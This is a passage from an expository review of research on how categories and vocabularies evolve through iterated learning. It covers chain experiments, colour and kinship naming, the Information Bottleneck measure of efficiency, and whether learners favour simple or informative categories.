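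The two-language example shows how the formula can go wrong. Suppose half of the learners see things that convince them completely of A, and the other half see things that leave them undecided. The formula gives an average of 75% A. But if these learners come in random order, and each samples after hearing one example, the chain ends at 87% A. The share is higher because undecided learners pick up A from convinced ones, who never pick up B.

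Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, in *When extremists win*, found the same kind of distortion in simulations. When learners had different priors, those with the strongest biases had far more than their share of influence, and the outcome didn't match the average prior. This is also a problem for the original theorem, whose proof requires everyone to have the same prior. Real people differ in memory, attention and experience, any of which can make one language easier for them to learn than another. A concept shared by a whole community may therefore have come from the strong biases of a few members.

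### Changing the world in the laboratory

Perfors and Navarro tested their argument in the experiment with 36 squares, which came in every combination of six sizes and six shades of grey. In one condition, the sizes and shades were evenly spaced. In another, a wide gap separated the three small sizes from the three large ones. In the last, the gap separated the dark shades from the light ones.

Each condition had only two chains of 20 people, and each chain began with 36 random three-letter words. Each person practised on half the squares and then typed a word for each of the 36, and those words became the next person's language. As in the first experiment with alien pictures, nobody removed ambiguous words, and the number of different words quickly fell.

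The researchers then measured how closely the final words' grouping of the squares matched two simple splits, one into large and small and the other into dark and light. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

| Condition | Match with large and small | Match with dark and light |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | -0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gap in the sizes | 0.70 | 0.08 |
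| Gap in the shades | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The participants were much alike in every condition, so a prior that ignores the squares can't explain the difference between conditions. The difference was large and in the same direction across the chains, although one of the two chains with a gap in the shades matched the gap less closely than the other.

But this was an easy test of the world's influence. When the squares were evenly spaced, neither size nor shade dominated the final languages, so people seem to have had no strong preference for the gap to overcome. The languages also started out random. Perfors and Navarro suggest starting a chain with words that sort the squares by size and then showing people a gap in the shades, which would test whether the world can overturn established categories. It's also not clear exactly how the gap had its effect. People may have formed expectations about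 what the words meant as soon as they saw the squares, as the theory says, or they may just have given each unfamiliar square the name of the one that looked most like it, which would usually be on the same side of the gap.

Perfors and Navarro returned to the subject in *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world* (2014) and again concluded that languages come to depend on both the learners' biases and the world. They changed "is shaped" in the 2011 title to "can be shaped". The more cautious wording seems right, because the effect depends on the world having clear structure and on learners noticing it.

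Their argument also explains why earlier experiments seemed to show only the effect of people's biases. The items in those experiments were spread roughly evenly, with no gaps between them, or varied equally in every feature, as the alien pictures did in colour, shape and movement. The items therefore gave learners no reason to prefer one way of dividing them over another. Navarro and colleagues accept that such experiments may still be a good way to measure priors, because participants don't have to relate what they learn to anything outside the task. But the experiments don't show that the world has no influence on categories outside the laboratory.

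### Where the prior comes from

We could defend the original theorem by treating whatever learners expect of a language, including what they learned from the world, as their prior. The chain then still converges to the prior. Perfors and Navarro object that this works only if all learners have seen exactly the same things, since otherwise their priors differ and the proof no longer applies. They are right, but their own result requires learners to have nearly the same expectations. When that result holds, the two theorems are almost the same. In both, a chain of samplers converges to whatever learners expect when they start learning words, and the disagreement is mostly about how much of that expectation to attribute to the learner.

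Researchers describe the prior differently. For Kirby, it represents what a learner's biology contributes to the task. Griffiths and Kalish include anything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, such as a limited working memory or what the learner already knows from other subjects, and they warn against reading the prior as a set of innate constraints specific to language. Griffiths and colleagues add that biases lead to good guesses only when they roughly fit the learner's surroundings.

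A chain with a given prior behaves the same way whether the prior came from evolution or from experience, so the mathematics can't be used to determine which it was. The two kinds of prior differ in how long they take to change when the world does. The people who saw squares with a gap in the sizes had no chance to evolve a preference for size. If they came to expect words for large and small, they did so within a single session, and different squares would have led them to expect something else. When experience shapes a prior this quickly, it is reasonable to attribute the resulting concepts to the world.

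An inherited bias, unlike one learned from experience, would stay the same if a child grew up somewhere else. Evolution may have fitted it to the surroundings of distant ancestors, but it would shape the child's concepts even where it no longer suited the surroundings. The learner then explains those concepts better than the world does, because the world influenced them only through the learner's evolutionary history. Most human priors are probably a mixture of inherited and learned biases. The distinction matters most when a new kind of learner enters the same world, because it could pick up the expectations that come from experience but would have no particular reason to share the inherited ones.

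## Do real vocabularies follow nature, need or ease of learning?

If the world shapes people's concepts, languages should agree most about things that nature divides sharply and least about things that it doesn't divide. Real vocabularies allow a rough test. In any one place, most large animals look clearly different, while colours shade into each other. Relatives and household containers are more complicated. Every relative belongs to a definite generation and side of the family, but there are many ways to group them, and people can make a container in almost any shape.

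### Plants and animals

People in many societies name living things at several levels, as English does with *plant*, *tree*, *oak*, *white oak* and *swamp white oak*. The anthropologist Brent Berlin compared these levels across cultures. According to the teaching site LON-CAPA, he concluded that a substantial majority of the groups people name correspond closely to groups that Western botanists and zoologists recognise independently. The match is best for groups like oaks and robins, and worst for broader groups such as trees and for subdivisions such as white oaks.

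Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, reports that folk names at the level of oaks and robins often correspond to a single scientific species or genus. This is mainly true of organisms that people notice easily, such as large vertebrates and flowering plants. But "bat" covers a whole order of mammals, and names for invertebrates can cover even larger groups.

The match is good for large animals and trees partly because each place has only some of the world's species. Most of the species that stand out in a given place are the only local members of their genus, so people don't have to decide where one kind ends and a similar one begins. When closely related species do live side by side, there is often no visible gap between them.

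Culture has more influence on the finer subdivisions. The Itzaj Maya divide mahogany into red and white, but Atran says the red kind appears no redder than the white. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain. He thinks the names probably come from the winds, since the Maya associate red with the east wind, which brings rain, and white with the deceptive north wind.

Scientific categories are not a fully independent standard, because biologists started from the same everyday idea of a species as everyone else and built theories to explain it. But robins breed with robins and not with crows, whatever anyone calls them. There is a strong case that the groups come from the world, at least for large animals.

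Usefulness could also explain part of the match. The International Society for Knowledge Organization describes a view that folk categories are accurate for things that matter in practical life, such as game animals, and much broader for things like ants. But ants are also small and hard to tell apart, so their broad categories could reflect either how little people need to distinguish them or how hard the differences are to see. Atran replies that no society classifies plants and animals only by whether they are useful or harmful.

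Nature and need may not conflict as explanations. In *Can a Use-based Taxonomy be Natural*, Jernigan studies how the Aguaruna of the Peruvian Amazon group trees and challenges the assumption that groups based on use must be artificial. Related trees tend to have similar wood and fruit, so someone who sorts trees by use may end up with much the same groups as a botanist.

Atran doesn't think the world alone shapes these concepts, either. He argues that people may have an evolved tendency to expect living things to come in kinds, each with a hidden nature that explains how its members look and behave. In one of his experiments, Maya and Midwestern American participants both preferred to draw conclusions about groups at the level of oaks and robins, although the Americans had little experience of nature at that level. The Americans could still have learned from school, books and television that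 species are important, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference is innate.

### Colours

Paul Kay and Brent Berlin surveyed colour words in 20 languages in 1969, then helped run the much larger World Color Survey from 1976 to 1980. That survey covered 110 unwritten languages of small, non-industrial societies. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2013) describe the procedure in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. An average of 24 speakers of each language named 330 coloured chips one at a time. Of these, 320 showed 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, and the other ten ran from white through grey to black. Speakers also picked the best example of each colour word.

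The languages have a lot in common, as Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) describe in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*. If a language has two main colour words, one usually covers white, red and yellow, and the other black, green and blue. If it has three, there is usually one for white, one for red and yellow, and one for the rest. Vagla and Martu-Wangka are unrelated languages spoken nearly 14,000 kilometres apart, but each has six basic colour words, and the two sets of words divide the chips in very similar ways.

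This agreement is not just chance, because real colour systems are more alike than the randomly shifted versions that Kay and Regier compared them with. But the real systems are still far from identical.

Speakers of one language don't always agree about colour words. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes a study in Tanzania in which Hadza speakers saw 23 coloured tiles. The average speaker named only about half of them, and the average tile got about eight different names from the group. Yet when one person used the same word for several tiles, those tiles fell within a single colour category common in other languages 74% of the time. This suggests that people can group colours similarly without learning the same words, which is easier to explain by shared eyesight than by teaching.

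*The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* suggests that the division between warm colours (reds and yellows) and cool ones (greens and blues) arises from how the visual system compares signals from two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye.

But shared eyesight doesn't determine any one language's colour vocabulary. In 2013, Baronchelli and colleagues repeated their simulations with various invented patterns of colour discrimination. The human pattern was one of a special class that made the simulated vocabularies resemble real ones. Even with the human pattern, an early accident could become fixed once a group had agreed on it, and some groups ended up with unusual vocabularies.

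### Relatives and containers

Relatives differ in sharp biological ways, but those differences don't settle which distinctions a language should use. A language could group grandparents by sex, by side of the family, by both or by neither. In *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles* (2012), Charles Kemp and Terry Regier compared the kinship vocabularies of 487 languages with many possible ones. They counted a vocabulary as complex if its words took many rules to define, and as uninformative if its words left listeners unsure which relative a speaker meant. Real vocabularies varied a lot, but they came close to the best possible trade-off between being simple and being informative. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also lists kinship among the domains it reviews in which vocabularies are near-optimal.

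Containers don't fall into natural groups the way animals fall into species or relatives into generations. Barbara Malt and colleagues, in *Knowing versus naming* (1999), showed 60 ordinary containers to speakers of English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinean Spanish. The names in the three languages grouped the containers differently, but speakers of all three judged the similarities between them in much the same way. So people can see the same similarities and still draw the boundaries between words in different places.

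| Domain | What the world supplies | How far languages agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | Clear gaps between most conspicuous local species | Close agreement at the level of oaks and robins |
| Relatives | Sharp distinctions that people can combine in many ways | Varied groupings, but few wasteful ones |
| Colours | A continuum | Similar groupings, with different numbers of words |
| Containers | Whatever people make | Different groupings, but similar judgments of similarity |

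Gaps in the world explain the top row well, but not why languages agree about colours as much as they do, or why such different kinship vocabularies are all fairly efficient.

### The price of a distinction

One explanation is that vocabularies have to balance simplicity against informativeness. The Information Bottleneck measures both in bits. If people mention each of the four grandparents equally often, a language with one word for all four uses 0 bits to distinguish them. English, with *grandmother* and *grandfather*, uses 1 bit, and Cantonese, with four words, uses 2.

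The formal name for this cost is complexity, written I(M;W), where M is the speaker's meaning and W is the word:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here p(m) is how often people need to express the meaning m, q(w|m) is the probability that a speaker who means m uses the word w, and q(w) is how common the word is overall. The sum covers every pairing of meaning and word. In the English case, speakers always use the same word for a given grandparent, and each word is used half the time, so the formula gives log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit.

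Accuracy, written I(W;U), is how much information the word gives a listener about U, the thing the speaker has in mind. A speaker usually knows exactly which grandparent they mean, so each extra bit of complexity adds a full bit of accuracy. But people can't pin down a shade of colour exactly, so the theory treats the meaning of a colour as a probability distribution over similar shades.

Suppose there are four equally common colours: light blue, dark blue, light red and dark red. A speaker who sees light blue is 75% sure of it and thinks there is a 25% chance it was dark blue, and the same goes for the other three. Efficient vocabularies keep this quantity as low as possible:

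I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth. This table uses a β of 2:

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Complexity minus 2 × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for blues, one for reds | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| One word for light colours, one for dark | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | -0.38 |

Of these four vocabularies, the one with words for blue and red is best for any β between 1 and about 5.3, and the one with four words is best above that. Dividing the colours into light and dark is just as complex as dividing them into blue and red, but it gives the listener very little information, because speakers often aren't sure whether a shade was light or dark. Having four words doubles the complexity for only 0.19 extra bits of accuracy. If β is below 1, it is never worth making distinctions, because a word can't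 carry more information about the world than it carries about the speaker's meaning.

Researchers can find the best vocabulary for each β and draw a curve showing the highest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. As β rises, categories split and the best vocabulary gains words.

This measure of complexity does not reflect how hard a vocabulary is to learn. In the earlier example of eight objects in two groups, the size rule and the arbitrary list each use their two words equally often, so both have a complexity of 1 bit, but the list is much harder to learn. A vocabulary could therefore be efficient by this measure and still be hard to teach.

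### How close do colour vocabularies come?

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, applied the theory to the World Color Survey and American English. They placed the colour chips in CIELAB, a colour space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They represented the meaning of each chip as a bell-shaped spread around its position, with a width based on the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart.

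For each language, the researchers chose the β at which it came closest to the theoretical limit and measured the remaining gap, where 0 would be perfect efficiency. The gap averaged 0.18. It also averaged 0.18 when they compared each language with the ideal vocabulary of the same complexity, so that the gap measured only lost accuracy. The ideal vocabularies looked much like the real ones, even though only β varied between languages.

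Whether colour vocabularies count as near-optimal depends on how complexity is measured. An earlier theory used the number of common colour words, and by that measure the average gap was 0.70. Counting words ignores how often people use each one and how sharply its meaning is defined. The bit-based measure includes both, which is a reason to prefer it.

The researchers also had to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. They inferred a distribution of need from each language's naming data, then averaged these distributions across languages. To guard against overfitting, they estimated need from some of the languages and tested the theory on the others. But if all languages share a bias for another reason, such as ease of learning, the researchers could have counted that bias as need.

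*Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) lists similar results for pronouns, names for animals and containers, and grammatical markers of number and tense. The languages that Malt and colleagues studied divided containers very differently, but languages don't have to agree to be efficient, since quite different vocabularies can come close to the limit.

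### What people need to talk about

Communicative need affects which distinctions are worth making. Suppose that 90% of conversations about the four colours are about reds, and a language has one word for red, one for blue and room for a third. Splitting the reds into light and dark would add 0.17 bits of accuracy, compared with only 0.02 for splitting the blues. Splitting the reds would also add more complexity, because people would use that distinction more often.

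In *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017) argue that languages favour warm colours for this reason. They imagined a speaker who names the colour of one of 80 chips and a listener who has to work out which chip it was. They used survey data on how people name the chips to calculate how uncertain the listener would be. Warm colours were easier to communicate than cool ones in all 110 languages of the World Color Survey and in the three languages they studied themselves.

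Gibson and colleagues then looked at 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. Objects tended to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool-coloured. The more often a colour belonged to an object, the more precisely people could communicate it. The researchers conclude that languages are better at describing warm colours because people mostly talk about objects.

They also compared English speakers with the Tsimane', who live by farming, hunting and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon. After hearing a Tsimane' colour word, an ideal listener would be about as uncertain as someone choosing among 29 equally likely colour chips, compared with 14 for English. The main difference was that Tsimane' speakers disagreed much more about which word to use. The two groups had similar numbers of common colour words, eight for the Tsimane' and ten for English speakers.

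This may be because colour is less useful to them. Gibson and colleagues showed people pairs of objects that differed only in colour, such as a green and a yellow banana or a red and a yellow cup, and asked them to name each one. The Tsimane' used colour words much less than English speakers, but used them more for manufactured objects than for natural ones. This fits the idea that industry makes colour words more useful by producing things that differ only in colour.

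These figures are calculated from how people name colours, not from watching them communicate. *The color communication game* points out that people may understand colour words they don't use themselves. If so, speakers who name colours differently may understand one another better than the figures suggest.

### Need or eyesight?

Shared eyesight could explain the difference between warm and cool colours, even if people need both equally. According to the review *Do we feel colours*, people can detect smaller differences between warm colours than between cool ones. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that fruit may have evolved warm colours because these colours catch the eyes of primates, who spread the seeds. In that case, primates' eyesight would have influenced which objects are warm-coloured.

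Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*. For each language, they had a computer sort the 80 chips into as many categories as the language had, based only on how similar the colours look. These artificial vocabularies also made warm colours easier to communicate, although need played no part in creating them. The pattern Gibson and colleagues found is therefore not clear evidence of need.

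Then they looked for effects of need in another way. If a vocabulary is as useful as it can be, the colours that people need most should be the ones it communicates most precisely. In mathematical terms,

−log p(c) = S(c) + a constant

where p(c) is how often people need the colour c, and S(c) is how uncertain a listener is on average after hearing a word for it. Zaslavsky and colleagues tested real languages against two estimates of need. One came from the artificial vocabularies and so reflected only eyesight. With that estimate, the correlation between the two sides of the equation was just 0.32. The other estimate came from the colours of objects in the photographs, and with that one it was 0.83.

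Part of any such correlation is built in, because the formula for S(c) includes p(c). This applies to both estimates, though, so it can't easily explain why the photographs fitted so much better. Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that eyesight and need both influence colour words, which seems reasonable. But the colours of objects in photographs are only an indirect measure of what people talk about.

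Twomey and colleagues estimated need, or how often people talk about each colour, separately for 130 languages. In an efficient vocabulary, the best example of a word should be the average of the colours it covers, weighted by need. If a word covers everything from pink to dark red and speakers choose a fairly dark red as its best example, they probably talk about dark reds more often than pinks. Many patterns of need could produce the same best examples, so the researchers chose the most even one.

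The researchers found that people's need to talk about colours varied up to 36-fold. It was highest for colours such as bright yellow and red, and lowest for those such as brown and pastel blue-green. The colours of ripe fruit in the diets of monkeys and apes scored higher than those of unripe fruit. The researchers then used these estimates to predict which word speakers would use for each colour chip, and compared the predictions with a separate naming task. For 84% of the languages in the World Color Survey, these predictions were more accurate than ones that assumed people need to talk about all colours equally.

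Need also varied between languages. It was 8.4% more similar when two communities lived in the same type of natural environment, and slightly less similar when they lived farther apart. Need was not significantly more similar between languages from the same family, as it should have been if the estimates mostly reflected vocabularies inherited from a common ancestor. These results are some evidence that local circumstances affect need, although language families are a crude measure of shared history.

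Nobody counted how often the speakers talked about each colour. The speakers might have picked some best examples because the chips were vivid, and the estimated need was slightly higher for more saturated chips. Twomey and colleagues reply that if this bias were large, the estimates wouldn't predict the naming task so well. That is a good answer to the worry about vivid chips, but a habit inherited from earlier speakers could move both a word's boundaries and its best example, and this method would count the result as need.

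### Why a good fit doesn't identify the cause

A vocabulary's efficiency depends on what we assume people see and need to say. In the example with four colours, blue and red made the best pair of words because speakers confused light and dark shades. If they instead confused blues with reds of the same lightness, words for light and dark would score 1 bit of accuracy and words for blue and red 0.19. Real languages come close to the limit, which shows that they suit the colour space and the needs that researchers assumed, but not whether eyesight, conversation or teaching produced the fit.

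In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required telling colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced complexity and accuracy in a very similar way to human languages. The researchers concluded that this efficiency doesn't depend on human biology and is a general property of communication with separate symbols. The result means, at least, that a vocabulary can become efficient without generations of human teaching.

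Ease of learning is another possible cause. In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals* (2020), Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik studied how easily neural networks learned artificial colour vocabularies that differed in how convex their categories were. A category is convex if, whenever it includes two colours, it also includes every colour between them. The networks learned convex categories more easily, and real colour words tend to be convex. But compact categories like these are also informative, so both explanations predict them.

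In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used neural networks to compare these explanations. When networks both learned from earlier ones and communicated, their colour vocabularies became efficient and similar to human ones. Learning alone, communication alone and the ease of learning convex categories didn't produce this result as clearly. This suggests that learning and communication work together rather than compete as explanations, though it doesn't show that human languages developed in the same way.

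Experiments on kinship words give more direct evidence because the learners were people. *Simple kinship systems are more learnable*, by Smith, Frank and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people were taught artificial sets of kinship words. Simpler sets were easier to learn, and people's mistakes tended to make the sets simpler and less informative. The researchers conclude that the pressure to be informative must come from elsewhere, such as conversation.

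Conversation might push vocabularies to be both simple and informative. In *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) describe the reasoning that a simpler vocabulary saves speakers effort, while a more informative one helps listeners. But Imel and colleagues argue that learners may favour efficient vocabularies even without conversation, because colour words moved toward the theoretical limit of efficiency in chains of people who only learned from one another.

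## Do learners simplify categories or make them more informative?

Researchers disagree about how a vocabulary changes as it passes along a chain of learners who never talk to one another. Some think learners only simplify it, in which case teaching alone would gradually wear away people's distinctions, and only the need to communicate would preserve them. Others think learners also favour vocabularies that would give a listener more information, in which case teaching could produce useful categories by itself.

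### Colour words without conversation

In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) ran 30 chains of 13 people, using the 330 colours of the World Color Survey. Each person saw a few colours labelled with made-up words and then chose one of the words for each of the 330 colours. The next person learned from a random sample of these answers. Each chain had between two and six words, and people saw six times as many examples as there were words, so someone in a three-word chain saw only 18 colours. The examples stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them.

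Twenty of the chains started with colours assigned to words at random, but their vocabularies soon became tidy. Carr and colleagues, in their study of random triangles, report that the words in the three-word chains came to stand for dark colours, light colours and reds. Some real languages with three colour words divide colours similarly. From the fourth person onward, the chains' vocabularies were on average about as close to those in the World Color Survey as the surveyed languages were to one another.

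Any tidy vocabulary resembles real ones more than a random vocabulary does. To check that tidiness alone didn't explain the match, Xu and colleagues shifted the chains' final vocabularies along the range of hues, which moved the categories but kept them just as tidy. The shifted versions matched real languages less well, so the chains had produced categories close to those of real languages.

The participants all spoke English, which might explain the match. To check, the researchers asked nine English speakers to sort the same colours using *black*, *white*, *red*, *green*, *yellow* and *blue*. The chains' vocabularies differed more from these speakers' sortings than the sortings differed from one another. But this is a weak test, because 16 of the 20 chains had fewer than six words and so couldn't have matched a six-word vocabulary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that separating general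 biases from the effects of English would require participants who speak many different languages.

Nobody in the experiment had to communicate, so the resemblance to real languages must have come from traits or knowledge people already had. These could include their eyesight, their habits of generalising and the colour words they knew.

### A gain in informativeness

Real vocabularies are informative, so vocabularies that come to resemble them as they pass along a chain of learners might become more informative too. *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication* (Guha, Carstensen and Regier, 2014) reports a new chain experiment in which they did. The increase in informativeness was closely related to how much the vocabularies resembled natural languages.

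Carstensen, Xu, Smith and Regier published a study under the same title in 2015. According to Carr and colleagues, it included a reanalysis of the colour chains and an experiment in which people learned words for spatial relationships, or how one thing is placed relative to another. In both, the vocabularies became more informative from one generation to the next.

The researchers measured this by imagining a listener who hears a word and guesses what the speaker meant, favouring the most typical things the word covers. A vocabulary's communicative cost is the average amount of information, in bits, that the listener still lacks. For the spatial words, this cost fell from about 5.8 to 5.5 bits. Carstensen and colleagues concluded that learners are biased toward informative vocabularies.

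### Sixty-four circles

That conclusion was surprising because earlier chains had lost most of their words unless people communicated or the researchers filtered out ambiguous words. So in 2020, Carr and colleagues tested the bias toward simple categories against the bias toward informative ones.

Their experiment used 64 circles, each with a line inside, covering every combination of eight circle sizes and eight line angles. People had up to four words for them.

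It helps to compare a few ways of dividing the circles among four words, with 16 circles each. Suppose a listener guesses at random among the circles that a word covers, and we count how many steps of size and angle the guess is off:

| Arrangement | What a description has to mention | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Nearly every circle separately | 5.0 steps |
| Four bands, each covering two neighbouring angles | Angle | 3.1 steps |
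| Four quadrants, such as small circles with low angles | Size and angle | 2.5 steps |

Bands are the simplest of these arrangements and quadrants are the most informative, but both are much simpler and more informative than the scattered words. A chain that starts from scattered words will therefore seem to become more informative at first, whichever bias its learners have. The biases lead to different results only later, when learners choose between bands and quadrants, or between keeping all four words and dropping some.

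Carr and colleagues confirmed this with simulated learners who saw half of the circles. At first, learners who favoured short descriptions grouped similar circles together, which lowered the communicative cost, but then they gradually lost words and the cost rose again. Their categories also tended to depend on only one feature. Learners who favoured low communicative cost kept all four words. At its ordinary strength, their bias had no other visible effect, but when the researchers made it 500 times stronger, the chains moved toward quadrants.

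The researchers then ran 12 chains with 224 people in all. Each person learned made-up words for 32 of the circles, saw each circle four times and earned a small bonus for correct answers. They then named all 64 circles, and their answers became the language taught to the next person. Each chain ran for at least ten people and stopped once two people in a row gave identical answers.

| Final vocabulary | Number of chains |
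|---|---|
| Four words | 1 |
| Three words | 8 |
| Two words | 1 |
| One word | 2 |

Eight chains ended up sorting the circles by angle alone, two sorted them by size alone, and two used the same word for all the circles. None ended with quadrants. Over the first ten generations, the vocabularies became simpler and people made fewer errors, but the communicative cost stayed the same. Similar circles increasingly shared a word, which helped the imagined listener, but having fewer words cancelled out the benefit.

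Carr and colleagues also tested which simulated learner was more likely to give the answers that people gave. The learner with a simplicity bias matched people's answers much better, even though the researchers let the informativeness bias become about 243 times its ordinary strength to fit the data as well as it could. They left out a quarter of the participants, whose answers were very different from what they had been taught, because including them gave a poor fit with either bias.

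Carr and colleagues compared learners who cared only about simplicity with learners who cared only about informativeness. A learner with some of each bias might have fitted better than either. They accept that people could have both biases, but argue that there is no reason to add a special bias for informative words if a general preference for simplicity already explains the results.

### How simplicity can look like informativeness

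If learners only simplify, Carr and colleagues also have to explain why the earlier chains became more informative. They argue that those chains had little chance to lose words. A vocabulary that can't drop words can still become simpler by grouping similar things under the same word, and this also helps a listener, so the gain in informativeness would be a side effect of simplification.

In the experiment with spatial words, people saw every item they would later have to name. Without a bottleneck on the number of examples, words should disappear only slowly. Carr and colleagues simulated these conditions with learners whose only bias was toward simplicity. Over ten generations, the information lost in communication fell from 5 bits to about 4.7, a drop similar to the one in the real experiment. Over 100 generations, the simulated learners lost words and this improvement gradually disappeared.

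The explanation is less secure for the colour chains. Carr and colleagues say the experiment forced people to use a certain number of words, but Xu and colleagues describe that number as a maximum. If people could drop words, the design alone can't explain why they kept them.

Colours also make it hard to tell a bias toward simplicity from a bias toward informativeness. People see hue and lightness as a single impression, so the simplest way to remember a colour category may be to remember a typical example and include whatever looks close to it. That would produce compact categories, and so would a bias toward informativeness. Carr and colleagues chose circles because people can consider size and angle separately, which makes a simple band different from an informative quadrant.

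Even with circles, how informative the categories are depends on how people see the circles. In the example above, quadrants are more informative if a step in size matters as much to a listener as a step in angle. If a step in angle mattered twice as much, bands sorted by angle would have a slightly smaller average miss than quadrants, making them both simpler and more informative. Carr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that distances on the grid closely match how different the circles look to people. But Imel and colleagues cite the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1964 that people tend to attend to only one of the two features. The missing quadrants are therefore weaker evidence for a simplicity bias than the lost words, because losing a word makes a vocabulary less informative whichever feature people attend to.

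### The same chains measured in bits

Imel and colleagues (2025), including Jennifer Culbertson and Simon Kirby from the 2020 study, reanalysed both the colour chains and the circle chains. This time they used the Information Bottleneck, which sets a limit on how accurate a vocabulary can be for the number of bits it uses. In both experiments, the vocabularies tended to move toward that limit over the generations and to become more like the ideal vocabularies along it.

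Getting closer to the limit doesn't by itself show that learners care about informativeness. A language with one word for everything is exactly on the limit, because it uses no bits and gives no accuracy. More importantly, most chains stopped somewhere between a single word and the most informative vocabulary they could have had. Imel and colleagues suggest that people were balancing simplicity and informativeness.

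To support this, they shuffled each chain's final vocabulary 1,000 times, changing which items each word covered but not how many. In all but two chains from each study, the real vocabulary was more efficient than every shuffled version. In the circle experiment, the exceptions must have been the two chains with a single word, because shuffling a one-word vocabulary leaves it unchanged.

This result is less informative than it sounds, because the Information Bottleneck's measure of complexity ignores which things share a word. The size rule and the arbitrary list illustrated this limitation, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) also note it in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. Imel and colleagues assumed that people need to refer to every circle equally often, so the shuffled vocabularies of circles were exactly as complex as the originals. The two could differ only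 in accuracy, which is higher when similar circles share a word.

The shuffling test mainly shows that the final categories grouped similar things together, which Carr and colleagues would expect from a simplicity bias alone. They measure simplicity by the length of a description, and a category whose items are scattered takes much longer to describe than one whose items form a band. Imel and colleagues are right that learners were not just minimising the number of bits their words used, since that would lead to a single word for everything. But Carr and colleagues attribute a different kind of simplicity to learners.

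A fairer comparison would be with other tidy vocabularies. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison by shifting the colour categories without breaking them up, but they tested resemblance to real languages rather than efficiency.

### The researchers' own doubts

Imel and colleagues call their finding somewhat surprising, because the participants never communicated. They suggest that people may have a flexible bias toward informativeness that is weaker when they have no need to be understood. But they also say the result could be an artefact of the experimental design.

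They estimated how people perceive the circles from the chains themselves, which is one reason for caution. Their model has a weight for how much angle matters compared with size, with 0.5 meaning that the two matter equally. They tried 11 weights on each chain and recorded which one made it look most efficient. The best weight was 0.7 for six of the 12 chains, and they then used 0.7 for all 12. The chains whose categories shifted to size looked most efficient at 0.3 or 0.4.

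Imel and colleagues argue that the weight can't explain why efficiency improved, since it stayed the same in every generation. This is only partly convincing, because most of the chains moved from a random scatter to bands of similar angles, and a model that gives angle more weight gives those bands a better score. Similar circles would share a word at the end of these chains whatever the weight, so efficiency would probably still improve, but how much depends on the weight. The two chains that sorted by size didn't reach the limit, as we would expect if the model gave size too little weight. The researchers plan to replace the fitted weight with people's judgments of how similar the circles look.

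The chains were also too short to show where the vocabularies would end up. Carr and colleagues stopped a chain as soon as two people in a row agreed, and say they would have expected the vocabularies to become simpler still if they had been able to run every chain for 50 generations. Three words could be a lasting balance between simplicity and informativeness, or a stage on the way to one word.

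### Evidence from beyond these chains

A similar dispute concerns case markers, which show a noun's role in a sentence. Some languages mark the object mainly when a listener might misunderstand. If a man hits a wall, nobody needs a marker to know who hit what, but if a man hits a woman, a marker helps. In 2012, Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport reported that people learning an artificial language used optional markers more often where the markers would prevent confusion, even though the learners never used the language to communicate.

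Smith and Culbertson, in *Communicative pressures shape language during communication (not learning)* (2025), found no evidence of the same bias when people recalled what they had learned. When people used the language with a partner, they marked the grammatical objects that were likely to cause confusion. This supports the view that informativeness comes from communication, although the study tested a rule about when to mark a noun, which is quite different from a set of categories.

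The evidence on case markers is mixed. Fedzechkina and Jaeger (2020), in *Production efficiency can cause grammatical change*, taught people artificial languages with either fixed or flexible word order. People used markers more when the order was flexible, and so a poorer guide to who did what, but only if the markers took extra effort to produce. They seem to have been balancing effort against clarity.

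Communication doesn't necessarily produce well-organised categories, either. Silvey, Kirby and Smith titled one paper *Communication Leads to the Emergence of Sub-optimal Category Structures*. Carr and colleagues describe a later study in which the same researchers compared people who sorted things alone, people who played communication games, chains of learners, and chains that also played the games. Communication alone did not produce the categories that worked best for communication. Learning from others made the categories more compact and therefore more useful.

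Real languages can also gain distinctions, which a simplicity bias alone wouldn't explain. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe research showing that Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, gained more and finer colour words over 40 years while staying close to the Information Bottleneck limit. They also report a 2026 study by Imel and Zaslavsky, which found that efficiency distinguished real colour vocabularies from hypothetical ones better than the convexity of categories did. But people communicate with these words as well as learn them, so neither finding shows that learners themselves favour informativeness.

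### An experiment that could decide

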